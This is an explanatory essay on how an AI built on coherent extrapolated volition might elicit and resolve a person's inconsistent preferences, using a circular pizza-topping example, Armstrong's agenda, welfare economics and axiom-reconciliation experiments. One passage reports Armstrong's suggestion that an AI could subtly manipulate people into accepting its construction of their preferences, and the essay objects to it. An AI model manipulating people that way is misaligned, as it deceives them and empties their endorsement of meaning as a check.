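# Asking people to resolve their inconsistent preferences: how an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition could elicit and test what they want

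## Extrapolated volition and the question put to people with inconsistent preferences

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better, so far as those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed it in 2004. CEV is difficult to apply even to one person, because a single person's preferences can conflict. One suggested remedy is to explain the conflict to the person and see what they then ask for, but it is hard to know when to trust the answer.

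### The proposal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, and extrapolating a volition means working out what a better-informed Fred would choose. For humanity as a whole, he looked for the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also matured together.

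Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a wiki that Yudkowsky helped to found, sorts these changes into three directions. The first is more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because you think they would ask for it if they could see inside. The second is more arguments. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. The third is more self-knowledge. A campaigner against green shoes may believe they are acting out of goodness, then change their mind when they see how much of their motive is bitterness toward people who wear green shoes.

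The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everybody, however well informed, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips (the field's stock example of a machine with a pointless goal), but they might still disagree about pizza toppings. So the AI prevents the paperclips and leaves the toppings alone. In the 2004 essay, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, and blocking something took less agreement than bringing it about. "Muddle" is Yudkowsky's term for self-contradiction, as in a person who would refuse a banana if you brought one and complain if you didn't. Inconsistent people lose influence under those rules, which is one reason to care how an AI handles them. Yudkowsky soon demoted the weighting rules to features that a later arrangement might or might not adopt.

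No existing system implements CEV, and Yudkowsky did not intend it for a first advanced AI. He called the essay obsolete in the essay itself, because he had confused a first procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a permanent system for people to live under. He meant CEV only as the first procedure, and added that he might scrap it altogether in 2005. Arbital reserves it for a second AI at the earliest, after one built for limited tasks, partly because phrases like "know more" are themselves hard to specify. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would rather hold AI to fixed standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. They object, correctly, that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" before anyone can tell whether its output is correct. But some pieces of that problem, such as the pizza toppings, are small enough to try on real people.

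### A circle of toppings

Suppose somebody prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and chooses accordingly when offered any two. Arbital presents this as a realistic case, since experimenters can produce circular preferences by picking three items so that each pair brings a different quality to mind. The person might choose between onions and pineapple by taste, between pineapple and mushrooms by texture, and between mushrooms and onions by how their breath will smell in that afternoon's meetings.

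No ranking fits these choices. Write u for how much the person wants each topping, and the choices require

u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions),

which puts onions above themselves. This is an inconsistency: a set of choices or judgments that cannot all follow from one ranking, or that break a rule the person accepts. Refusing to deal with the person until they sort themselves out would be no help, and neither would serving them the helper's own favorite, green peppers. Arbital's page offers four better ideas:

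- Put all three toppings in front of them at once and serve whichever they pick.
- Work out how much they would enjoy each one, from the intensity of the emotion in their brain, and serve the most enjoyable.
- Let them choose their own toppings, and concentrate on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous, since that is something they definitely want.
- Work out what they would ask for after learning what a preference reversal is (a preference that flips with the way the options come up) and hearing about their own circle. If that answer "varies wildly" with the exact explanation, go back to one of the other three ideas.

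Offering all three options at once produces an answer, but no reason to prefer it to the answers the person gave when choosing between pairs. Arbital's own list of bad ideas shows a limit of going by enjoyment. Pepperoni might taste best to a vegetarian, but serving it would still be wrong. Leaving people to their own choices is fine for lunch, but it is less useful when an AI has to act on one option or another and doing nothing is also a choice.

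Explaining the circle lets the person decide what to do about their own conflict, whereas the formal rules that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed would settle it for them. It also applies CEV on a small scale, because the person learns what a preference reversal is, hears the case for being consistent (or for not bothering), and finds out that their own preferences form a circle. The extrapolation covers little "distance", Yudkowsky's term for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. He thought that people helping their friends should stay at short distance, where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. By the same standard, a person who hears about their circle and keeps all three preferences has also given an answer.

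### How wildly is "wildly"?

The fallback in that last idea is already a reliability test. The AI would offer several fair explanations of the same circle, see what the person asks for after each, and use the answer only if it stays the same. But Arbital doesn't specify how many explanations to try, what makes one fair, or how much disagreement counts as wild.

Suppose a person hears ten explanations and chooses a topping after each, picking onions six times and pineapple and mushrooms twice each. Someone choosing at random among the three toppings would have about a 23% chance of picking one of them six or more times, but only about a 1% chance of picking one eight or more times. Requiring six matching choices would therefore mistake random choices for a preference fairly often, while requiring eight would exclude people whose preference is real but mild. Which error is worse depends on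 what the AI is about to do with the answer. No threshold helps if all ten explanations are slanted the same way, since slanted explanations can easily produce agreement.

Another practical problem is that a person can learn only once that their preferences are circular. By the second explanation they already know, and they may repeat their first answer. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning people different explanations, and such experiments do find that explanations can change answers. But the results describe a group, so they don't show whether this particular person would have asked for pineapple if they had heard a different explanation. An AI with a good model of the person could try all ten explanations on the model, but the test would then be only as trustworthy as the model.

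In the 2004 design, an AI that finds too much muddle or unpredictability leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down safely. Yudkowsky called it "a huge no-no" to force a confident answer out of a method that had proved inadequate. Letting people pick their own toppings is the fallback closest to this policy.

### Asking, pooling and predicting

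The most direct way to learn what someone would want after an explanation is to give the explanation and ask. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may misreport what they want and that the phrasing of a question can influence them. A framing effect occurs when wording, order or display changes the answer although the substance of the question is the same.

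People may sometimes have no preference for framing to distort until they answer the question. A preference formed while answering, rather than held beforehand and reported, is called a constructed preference. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to help people work out their values in dialogue, starts from the view that in new situations, reflection turns vague values into concrete preferences. If that happens with the toppings, the explanation helps create a favorite rather than uncovering a secret one. Two fair explanations could then produce two different requests, neither of them a mistake. People decide plenty of things this way, so the answers aren't worthless, but an AI shouldn't treat them as measurements of preferences that already existed.

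It is easier to learn from the answers of many people and apply the result to this one. Recommender systems do this when they predict that a user will like what similar users liked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, uses crowd ratings of a model's replies. Those ratings are mostly first reactions. Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate AI when asked but then reward the reply that feels right, so the ratings diverge from what the same people would want after thinking it over. One could in principle collect answers from people who had just been told that their own preferences were circular. Even then, if most of them settled on onions, that would be evidence of how the next person would answer, not the answer itself.

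CEV relies on the third option, predicting the answer without asking. Yudkowsky imagined using a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what they would think after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. Past choices alone aren't enough to build such a model. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behavior without making assumptions about what rational behavior is. In the toppings example, the person may like onions best and mushrooms least, and make a mistake when choosing between those two. Or they may like pineapple best and onions least, or mushrooms best and pineapple least. All three rankings fit the choices equally well, because each treats a different choice as the mistake.

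Asking could break that tie. It also keeps the person involved, which matters for consent as well as accuracy. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people have consented to, where they authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from imposition, where somebody else defines those goals for them. An AI that predicts how you would resolve your circular preferences, and acts on that prediction without asking you, needs some authorization of that kind. It also needs to actually ask some people, or nobody will find out when its predictions are bad.

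### Wanting one wish to win

A woman in bed at midnight wants to watch another video on her phone. She also wants to sleep, and she would like the wish for sleep to win. That last wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who is told that their three pizza choices form a circle, and asked which one they would give up, if any, is also being asked for a meta-preference.

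Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference, so a faint wish to be the kind of person who likes mushrooms is no reason to serve mushrooms to someone who can't stand them. They also point out that the usual method of finding out what people "really" want is itself a meta-preference. That method gives people full information, plenty of time and no pressure, but some people feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives, and a calm interview is biased against their view from the start.

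### What a good answer might need

Three properties seem desirable in the answer: it stays the same when the question is reworded, it lasts over time, and the person endorses it on reflection. It is easy to find answers that have only one of these.

- **Survives rewording only.** A hungry man walks past a stall frying onions. Explain his circle to him any way you like and he asks for onions. The next day he wants mushrooms, and thinks the smell made the decision for him.
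- **Lasts only.** An employee gets the same pension form every January and ticks the option at the top. Ten years of identical answers look like a settled preference. Had the form listed the options in reverse she would have ticked the other one, and when a colleague points this out she disowns the choice.
- **Endorsed only.** After one explanation of his circle, a man decides that texture is what matters, thinks it over, and is happy with pineapple. Another fair explanation would have made him equally happy with onions. A month later he has changed his mind anyway.

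An answer can also pass two of the tests and fail the most important one. A smoker may ask for a cigarette every day for thirty years, however the question is worded, and wish throughout that she didn't want one. Her preference would seem extremely reliable when tested with repeated surveys and reworded questions, and only asking whether she wants to want cigarettes would reveal the conflict.

Deciding when to ask for a person's endorsement is also difficult. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at the end. The result depends on which moment counts as the end. A hard training program may look like a mistake in week two and a good decision after a year. And if the AI has changed what the person wants in the meantime, they will be judging by preferences the AI helped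 form.

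## Theories of how conflicting preferences should be resolved

Behavior alone can't show which of the circular pizza choices is the mistake. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proved the general result with Mindermann and concluded that the AI needs to consider more than behavior. In 2019 he published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences, contradictions included, into a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes by giving each one a score. Welfare economists have tried to work from the choices alone.

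### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, his term for preferences that compare two situations along one axis and hold everything else fixed, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor. Each belongs to a mental model, the small sketch of the world the person has in mind while comparing. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong writes the judgment as a function of two states of affairs. Its sign gives the preferred state, its size gives the strength of the preference, and swapping the states flips the sign. He admits that he chose to treat these judgments as the person's preferences and that the facts don't require it.

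On this account, the pizza choices don't contradict each other. The person judged each pair on a different quality, so they have three partial preferences in three mental models. These preferences become a problem when the person has to combine them to make a single choice.

People have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment, so the next step is to ask about them. Because asking can also create preferences, Armstrong wants each question to be short, not too far from ordinary experience, and the first of its kind in perhaps a week. He calls these one-step hypotheticals. One example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. Nobody can ask a person thousands of "first" questions, so the AI has to estimate most of the answers. Armstrong describes the exercise as "the very first tentative step of CEV".

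*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) predicts that a person's answers will conflict. In its example, someone prices a small violin. The prices average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. An AI could take the average, or it could try to work out whether the morning, midday or evening answers represent the person best, and whether their liking for handmade things is a real commitment or a passing feeling. It would have to use the person's meta-preferences to decide.

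Armstrong thinks that in practice the AI can get only one or two answers before its questions change the person's attitude to the violin and contaminate later answers. A commenter asked whether the early answers might be the contaminated ones, since people who think for longer usually end up with better opinions. If thinking about a question does contaminate the answer, the AI shouldn't give someone a talk about preference reversals before asking about toppings. Armstrong does allow for people who want to be moved by good arguments, but only where a short stream of information would move them, since many different theories can sound convincing to someone who listens for long enough.

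The AI then sorts the answers by level. Preferences about the world and about oneself go at the bottom, with meta-preferences above them. Preferences about how to combine preferences go at the top, such as a philosopher's wish that simple principles get extra weight. Each level may refer only to levels below it. The AI combines the top level first, uses the result to adjust the weights one level down, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom.

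There it extends each partial preference to options the person never compared on that axis, and adds everything up. Here is how that might go for the toppings, with invented scores from 0 to 3:

| Topping | Taste | Texture | Breath | Total, equal weights | Total, taste counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Pineapple | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Mushrooms | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

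The scores fit all three original judgments, and the preferences no longer form a circle, because totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest. But the person's choices fixed only one comparison in each column. The AI had to fill in the rest, and whether pineapple or onions wins depends on the weights. So the AI would learn more by asking how much breath matters compared with taste than by asking about toppings again.

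Adding up scores could let a high enough score for flavor outweigh a vegetarian's refusal of pepperoni. For preferences about what kind of person one is, Armstrong suggests a "smooth minimum", a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score, so that other scores can't easily make up for a serious violation.

The AI therefore constructs the utility function. Other reasonable scores, weights and formulas would give different functions, and Armstrong doesn't think there is a true one for the AI to check against. He wants an adequate result, and hopes that most versions of the method would avoid disaster because the total includes all of people's strongest and most general preferences, such as not killing everyone. He insists on a utility function because it is more stable than inconsistent preferences, which events may push a person or an AI to change.

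### What the critics said

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the agenda but doubts that people know how to combine their own preferences. People often say things about how to do this that would be disastrous if an AI took them literally, so each extra layer of meta-reasoning makes the result harder to trust. It also compares the agenda to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand for years before large learned models outperformed those features.

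A reader of that critique proposed a simpler procedure in which the AI finds every reasonable generalization of the person's answers, makes up cases where the generalizations conflict, and asks about those cases. For the toppings, the AI might ask whether the person would still pick mushrooms over onions on a day without meetings. This is a good way to choose questions. The critic replied that people give muddled answers about what an AI should do with the distant future, which is a much bigger problem for CEV than for lunch.

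Armstrong himself also pointed out that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they are likely to say no simply because a machine said it. He suggested involving them in the construction and perhaps, if the result was known to be safe, subtly manipulating them toward accepting it. One reader objected that anyone who found out about the manipulation would trust the AI less. Manipulation would also make the person's endorsement worthless as a test, since the AI would be producing the approval it was meant to check for.

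### The regress of meta-preferences

Sorting by level helps only if the top level is in order. There is an argument that it may never be:

1. Some of a person's preferences conflict, and the AI has to act, so something must rank them.
2. If the ranking is to be the person's own, it must come from another of their preferences, which makes it a meta-preference.
3. Meta-preferences can conflict too. Someone may want a simple moral code and also want to protect the untidy variety of things they care about.
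4. By the same reasoning, only a preference one level higher can rank those.
5. Nothing guarantees that any level is free of conflict.

Appealing to higher-order preferences therefore either goes on forever or stops somewhere that the person's preferences didn't choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) reaches the same conclusion about choices between choices, which have "no logical stopping point". Its example involves timing, as does the case of the woman in bed with her phone. In the afternoon she would choose an early night, but at midnight she chooses another video. You could ask her which choice should count, but you would have to ask before midnight, when she is still at a distance from the video, so you would be counting her afternoon preference twice.

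The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Armstrong thinks that preferences are rarely exact opposites and that a compromise usually exists, such as a half-and-half pizza. When the options can't be divided, the AI needs a stopping rule. Armstrong's rule is a default in which the AI combines the top-level preferences using the standard method, even if some of them conflict with that method. This gives up the second premise, because the designer chooses the default.

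Another rule is to stop at the first level where the person has a clear and unopposed answer. The AI would ask which of the three pizza choices they want to give up and, if they were torn, how they would like to settle it. Most people probably run out of opinions after two or three rounds, so the regress may be short. But the person may not have thought much about an unopposed answer at the third level. Instead of trying to remove the conflict, the AI could decide how much of it to tolerate.

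### Putting up with some conflict

*Constructive Alignment* gives that last idea a formal shape. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. At each time t, a quantity D(t) measures how far the layers disagree about what to do, given the person's situation and beliefs. An AI may follow only those policies that keep the running total within a limit:

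J = Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε

Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the tolerance. If the layers are rankings, D can be based on how many pairs of options they put in opposite orders. For example, if a short-term want ranks the toppings onions, pineapple, mushrooms, and a wish to be considerate in meetings ranks them in reverse, the two layers disagree on all three pairs. This count would miss preferences that run in a circle within a single layer, because that layer has no ranking to compare.

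The result depends heavily on the settings. If D is 0.2 a day for ten days, the total is 2 when γ is 1 and about 1.3 when γ is 0.9. A tolerance of 1.5 would forbid the first and allow the second, though the person is equally torn in both. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open the division into layers, the measure of disagreement and the size of the tolerance, and acknowledges that these choices are partly moral.

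There is more than one way to lower J. Take a parent who works long hours to support their family and hardly sees them as a result. *Constructive Alignment* would have the parent rethink the work, but caring less about the family would lower J just as well. A separate constraint limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. This would rule out a sudden change of heart, but it doesn't restrict the direction of the change.

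### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel don't ask why people choose as they do. They describe a choice situation by its set of options, X, and by an "ancillary condition", d, which covers features such as the order of a menu that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect anyone's judgment of the result. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then x is unambiguously better than y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available:

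x P\* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

Someone who has chosen only between pairs of toppings still has circular preferences under this rule, so the AI must also offer all three at once. Suppose the person picks onions. They have never taken pineapple when onions were available, so onions beat pineapple. They have never taken mushrooms when pineapple was available, so pineapple beats mushrooms. Neither onions nor mushrooms beat the other, because the person took mushrooms from the pair and onions from the three. Onions are the only unbeaten topping, so they are the best choice. If the kitchen later runs out of pineapple, onions and mushrooms are both acceptable.

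The rule can't produce a circle if the person has chosen from every combination of options. If it did, each option in the circle would be worse than another one in it. The person then couldn't choose any of them when offered all of them at once, which contradicts the assumption that they choose something from every combination.

In the pizza case, the topping the person picks from all three will win. Arbital's first suggestion gives the same result, but a better reason for it is that the three-way pick contradicts only one of the person's three choices between pairs.

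Now suppose they pick onions from one menu and pineapple from another that lists the toppings in a different order. The rule then can't rank onions against pineapple either. Pineapple still beats mushrooms, so onions and pineapple both remain candidates. If they pick mushrooms from a third menu, the rule eliminates nothing. It ignores how often they pick each topping, so this would be true even if they nearly always picked onions. Asking in more ways can only add unresolved comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no rule of this kind can do better without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

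Bernheim and Rangel would sharpen the results by discarding choices in which the person misperceived the options. American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they look left, even though they know the traffic comes from the right, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. They call a choice a mistake if the person misperceived the options and the person's other choices contradict it. This definition is narrower than one that counts any choice a person would take back on review.

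It also limits what an explanation can do. If an explanation tells people something new about the options, such as that the refrigerator holds only lemonade, the AI can discard what they asked for before they knew. But someone with circular preferences may already understand every pizza perfectly. Telling them about the circle doesn't correct a misperception, so their next choice has no more authority than the earlier ones. To give it more, the AI needs a further reason, such as the person's acceptance of the rule their choices broke. Experiments can test whether people accept such rules.

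Someone also has to decide which features count as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest looking at what would change if another person made the choice for you. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the option being chosen. You would also still have meetings that afternoon, so eating onions at lunch on a workday is a different option from eating them on a Saturday.

### Is there a consistent chooser inside?

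Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a common approach in economics, which treats a person's inconsistency as a mistake and tries to reconstruct what they would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. There may be no such agent. If the person has only reactions to taste, texture and breath, with no rational agent beneath them, the question "which of your three choices was the mistake?" has no answer.

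This objection applies to CEV whenever CEV is said to find what someone wanted "all along". It has little force in the case of Fred and the diamond, because Fred has a settled aim and one false belief. It is stronger for the pizza eater, who has neither. Armstrong's method avoids the problem by constructing its result, and P\* avoids it by relying only on choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later account of the P\* approach, cites as an advantage that the rule needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

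*The Econ within or the Econ above*, whose title uses economists' nickname for a perfectly rational person, gives the best reply on behalf of reconstruction. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A person's choices can fail to fit together even if there is no consistent chooser behind them.

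That seems right, and it justifies telling people when their preferences are circular. But structural rationality alone gives no reason to resolve the circularity one way rather than another, so a person who says which choice they would give up may still be constructing that preference on the spot.

### Advisers who know too much

Several philosophers have held that what is good for you is whatever a fully informed, fully rational version of you would advise you to want. The ideal version has to be an adviser because its own wants would be no use to you: it already knows when the film starts, so it has no wish to look up the times. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies to CEV four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised against such theories in 1994:

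- A person changes over time, so they have many ideal versions, and these may disagree.
- You can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may spoil your judgment of the next. The adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it.
- Getting all those memories back might drive the adviser mad.
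- An adviser used to perfection might decide that the actual you would be better off dead.

The forgetting sounds far-fetched, but it is what an experimenter would want in order to try two explanations on the same person.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that Sobel's opponents were defining what is good for a person, so a single bad case could refute them, while CEV needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good. The AI could simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and let them settle disagreements by voting and trading in a kind of parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No version would need amnesia, because none would have to live every life. The paper concedes that the fourth objection still stands, and that no member of the parliament would have the experience to compare every life.

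A commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when it isn't accepted as a final answer to conflicts between people. The pizza example shows why this is a fair question. Suppose three versions of the person rank the toppings onions, pineapple, mushrooms; pineapple, mushrooms, onions; and mushrooms, onions, pineapple. By two votes to one, they prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Each version has consistent preferences, but their votes reproduce the person's original circular preferences. Trading might break the deadlock, but the result would then depend on the rules for trading.

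Yudkowsky answered the fourth objection in the comments. He argued that an adviser would see your life as a terrible loss only if it measured your life against its own. People do judge by gains and losses, and typically weigh losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as gains, but this habit produces circular preferences. Any process that made someone's wishes consistent would have to remove it, and the adviser would then see improvements to your life as improvements. He also doubted that living a life makes you the best judge of it, since a version of him addicted to heroin would recommend heroin. The heroin example is convincing, but his first argument works only if the AI already has a good way of making inconsistent wishes consistent, which is what everyone is still looking for.

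The philosopher Connie Rosati questioned in 1995 whether a fully informed adviser would have any authority over you. Someone who had absorbed what it is like to live all your possible lives might be so unlike you that their approval would mean little. For questions about toppings, the best answer to this objection is to keep the extrapolation short. A person who has just spent ten minutes hearing about preference reversals is still recognizably the same person, and the AI can ask them whether they accept the result. This answer gets weaker as the extrapolation approaches full CEV.

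The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that idealizing a person's values can lead to different results. The same person might settle on different values if they reflected with different teachers or heard the same arguments in a different order, and nothing in their present attitudes would determine which values were correct. Armstrong made a similar point about concepts in AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He said that when an old concept breaks down, it sometimes has one real successor, as Newtonian ideas did when relativity arrived, and sometimes several.

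If a person could resolve their conflicting preferences in several ways, this is a problem only where the resolutions call for different actions. An AI could treat the possible futures of one person as CEV treats different people, acting where they agree and leaving the rest open. If they all want pizza but disagree about the topping, the AI would order pizza and leave the topping open. This approach would often leave the AI without instructions.

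A comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's work, suggests looking for the reasons why informed desires change, such as fun, intimacy or autonomy, and consulting those directly instead of the advisers. If someone chooses onions after an explanation that focuses on taste, but mushrooms after one that mentions the afternoon's meetings, the AI can ask how much taste and the meetings each matter to them today.

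## Experiments that show people their own inconsistencies

Researchers have been showing people their own inconsistent choices since the 1960s. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives a series of risky decisions, along with arguments for and against five rules of decision theory. He then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the choices fitted the rules either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally pushed the executives toward the rules.

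Rules of this sort, called axioms, are general requirements for consistent choice. The pizza eater breaks the axiom of transitivity, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. MacCrimmon brought up his axioms only after the executives had made their choices, so he couldn't tell whether they had wanted to follow the axioms all along or were agreeing with him because he was the expert.

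### Endorse, choose, reconcile

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reversed the order by first asking 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which axioms they wanted their choices to obey. They turned each axiom into a rule that could choose for the person. If someone signed up for transitivity and then preferred gamble A to B and B to C, the rule would pick A when the choice was between A and C. Someone who hadn't signed up would make that last choice themselves. One randomly drawn decision from the session determined each person's earnings, so signing up for a bad rule could cost them money.

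Participants saw each rule as a pattern of colored circles, and a circle could stand for any gamble with prizes from $0 to $30. The experiment mixed six axioms with six "control" axioms that gave the opposite instruction. The control for transitivity would give the participant C in the example above. People who chose rules out of politeness or laziness would have chosen the controls too. On average, about 85% of participants chose an axiom and about 10% chose its control.

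People then made 33 choices between gambles, similar to ones that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Endorsing an axiom did not make people less likely to break it. They broke the axioms they had endorsed 30% of the time and the ones they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The last stage was reconciliation, the step in which a person sees an inconsistency of theirs and may change the choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict standing. Take the axiom about irrelevant alternatives, which holds that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your pick. In colored circles, the rule is that if you choose black from black, gray and white, the program will choose black for you from black and gray. Suppose a participant signs up for this rule and later meets three gambles, each of which pays nothing if it doesn't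 win:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Gray: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

White is a decoy. It has the same chance of winning as black but a smaller prize, so it makes black look good. The participant takes black when all three are on offer, and gray when only black and gray are. At the reconciliation stage they see something like this:

| On offer | You chose | The rule would choose |
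|---|---|---|
| Black, gray, white | Black | |
| Black, gray | Gray | Black |

A note underneath explains in neutral language why the rule implies a different choice. The participant can switch to gray in the first row, switch to black in the second, cancel the rule, or leave everything as it is.

### Repairs, refusals and shrugs

Participants ran into 468 conflicts between their choices and axioms they had signed up for. In an appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck give the outcomes question by question, and they add up as follows:

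| Axiom | What it asks | Conflicts | Choice changed to fit | Axiom dropped | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep your pick when an option you didn't want disappears | 63 | 49 | 1 | 12 |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 56 | 41 | 95 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, take A over C | 41 | 27 | 2 | 7 |
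| Independence | Keep your pick when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 33 | 15 | 45 |
| Branch independence | Keep your pick when a part that both gambles share is swapped for another | 22 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 52 | 41 | 0 | 7 |
| All six | | 468 | 218 | 59 | 175 |

In the 16 conflicts missing from the last three columns, people changed their choices but either cancelled the axiom as well or still broke it.

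Nielsen and Rehbeck call a broken axiom a mistake if the person corrects the choice on review, and intentional if the person keeps the choice and rejects the axiom. When people resolved a conflict in one of these two ways, they corrected the choice almost four times as often as they rejected the axiom. But in 124 conflicts where people had accepted a control axiom and then broken it, they changed the choice 25 times and rejected the axiom 44 times. So they weren't simply following any axiom they were shown.

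But 191 of the 468 conflicts, about two in five, ended without a clean resolution. A procedure that has to tell an AI which topping to serve would get no usable instruction in those cases. Leaving a conflict unresolved can be a considered answer, since someone may accept transitivity as a general rule and still want to make an exception. The experiment also didn't force people to choose, because it could pay out on any of the conflicting decisions separately.

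Leaving a conflict alone can also mean that the person is tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time an axiom came up for review and 40% the last time. That rise could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment, which charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. An AI that raises a dozen inconsistencies in one sitting will probably learn little from the last few.

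Many people may not want help resolving their inconsistencies. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants to rank the axioms they had chosen against a $1 payment, and only 46% would give up the dollar to have their reconsidered choices count for at least one axiom. That is understandable, because little money was at stake in most questions. The gambles' average payoffs differed by $0 to $6, with a mean difference of just under $1.75. People might pay more to resolve inconsistencies in preferences that mattered more to them.

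The transitivity row supports the pizza procedure less than it seems to, because very few of its conflicts are circles like the pizza eater's. Of the 41 conflicts, 32 came from a list that offered one gamble against a series of rising sure payments. A person broke transitivity there by switching back and forth, for example by taking $14.50 over the gamble and then the gamble over $15. Since everyone prefers $15 to $14.50, those choices form a circle, but it is the sort people make by losing concentration. The other nine conflicts came from three gambles compared in pairs. People changed a choice in five of those, dropped the axiom in two and left two unresolved.

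### Which axioms people repair

By 2026, dozens of papers were citing this experiment as evidence that broken axioms are mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got identical results. They then changed how it counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the conflicts, so people with many conflicts influenced the result more than people with few, and dominance alone supplied 194 of the 468. Bayle and colleagues worked out a repair rate for each person and each rule:

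repair rate = (share of questions breaking the rule before review − share after repairs) ÷ share before

Someone who breaks a rule in three questions out of four and repairs two of them lowers their violation rate from 0.75 to 0.25, a repair rate of two thirds. The researchers then compared the repair rate for each axiom with the rate for its control. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives had clearly higher repair rates than their controls. For the other four axioms, the difference was too small or too uncertain to rule out chance.

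This doesn't show that people meant to break the other four. For consistency and branch independence, the comparison was hardly possible because so few people had signed up for the controls that there were only seven conflicts with one control and eight with the other. People corrected 41 of the 52 consistency violations, as high a proportion as for irrelevant alternatives. The result for independence is firmer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online test of that axiom with 500 people, participants changed their choices to resolve 31% of conflicts with the axiom and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

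Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment in March 2025, on irrelevant alternatives only, with 451 people recruited online. They registered their analysis in advance. The effect was there again, but much smaller:

| Irrelevant alternatives | Original laboratory study | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Signed up for its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Repair rate, axiom | 71% | 21% |
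| Repair rate, opposite | 17% | 7% |

Alarmingly, 51% of participants asked a program to give them gray whenever they had shown that they liked black better. Some of them probably misread the circles or weren't paying attention, which makes it harder to treat signing up for the real axiom as a considered endorsement. An AI that explains axioms to ordinary people would have this problem too, unless it checked that they had understood.

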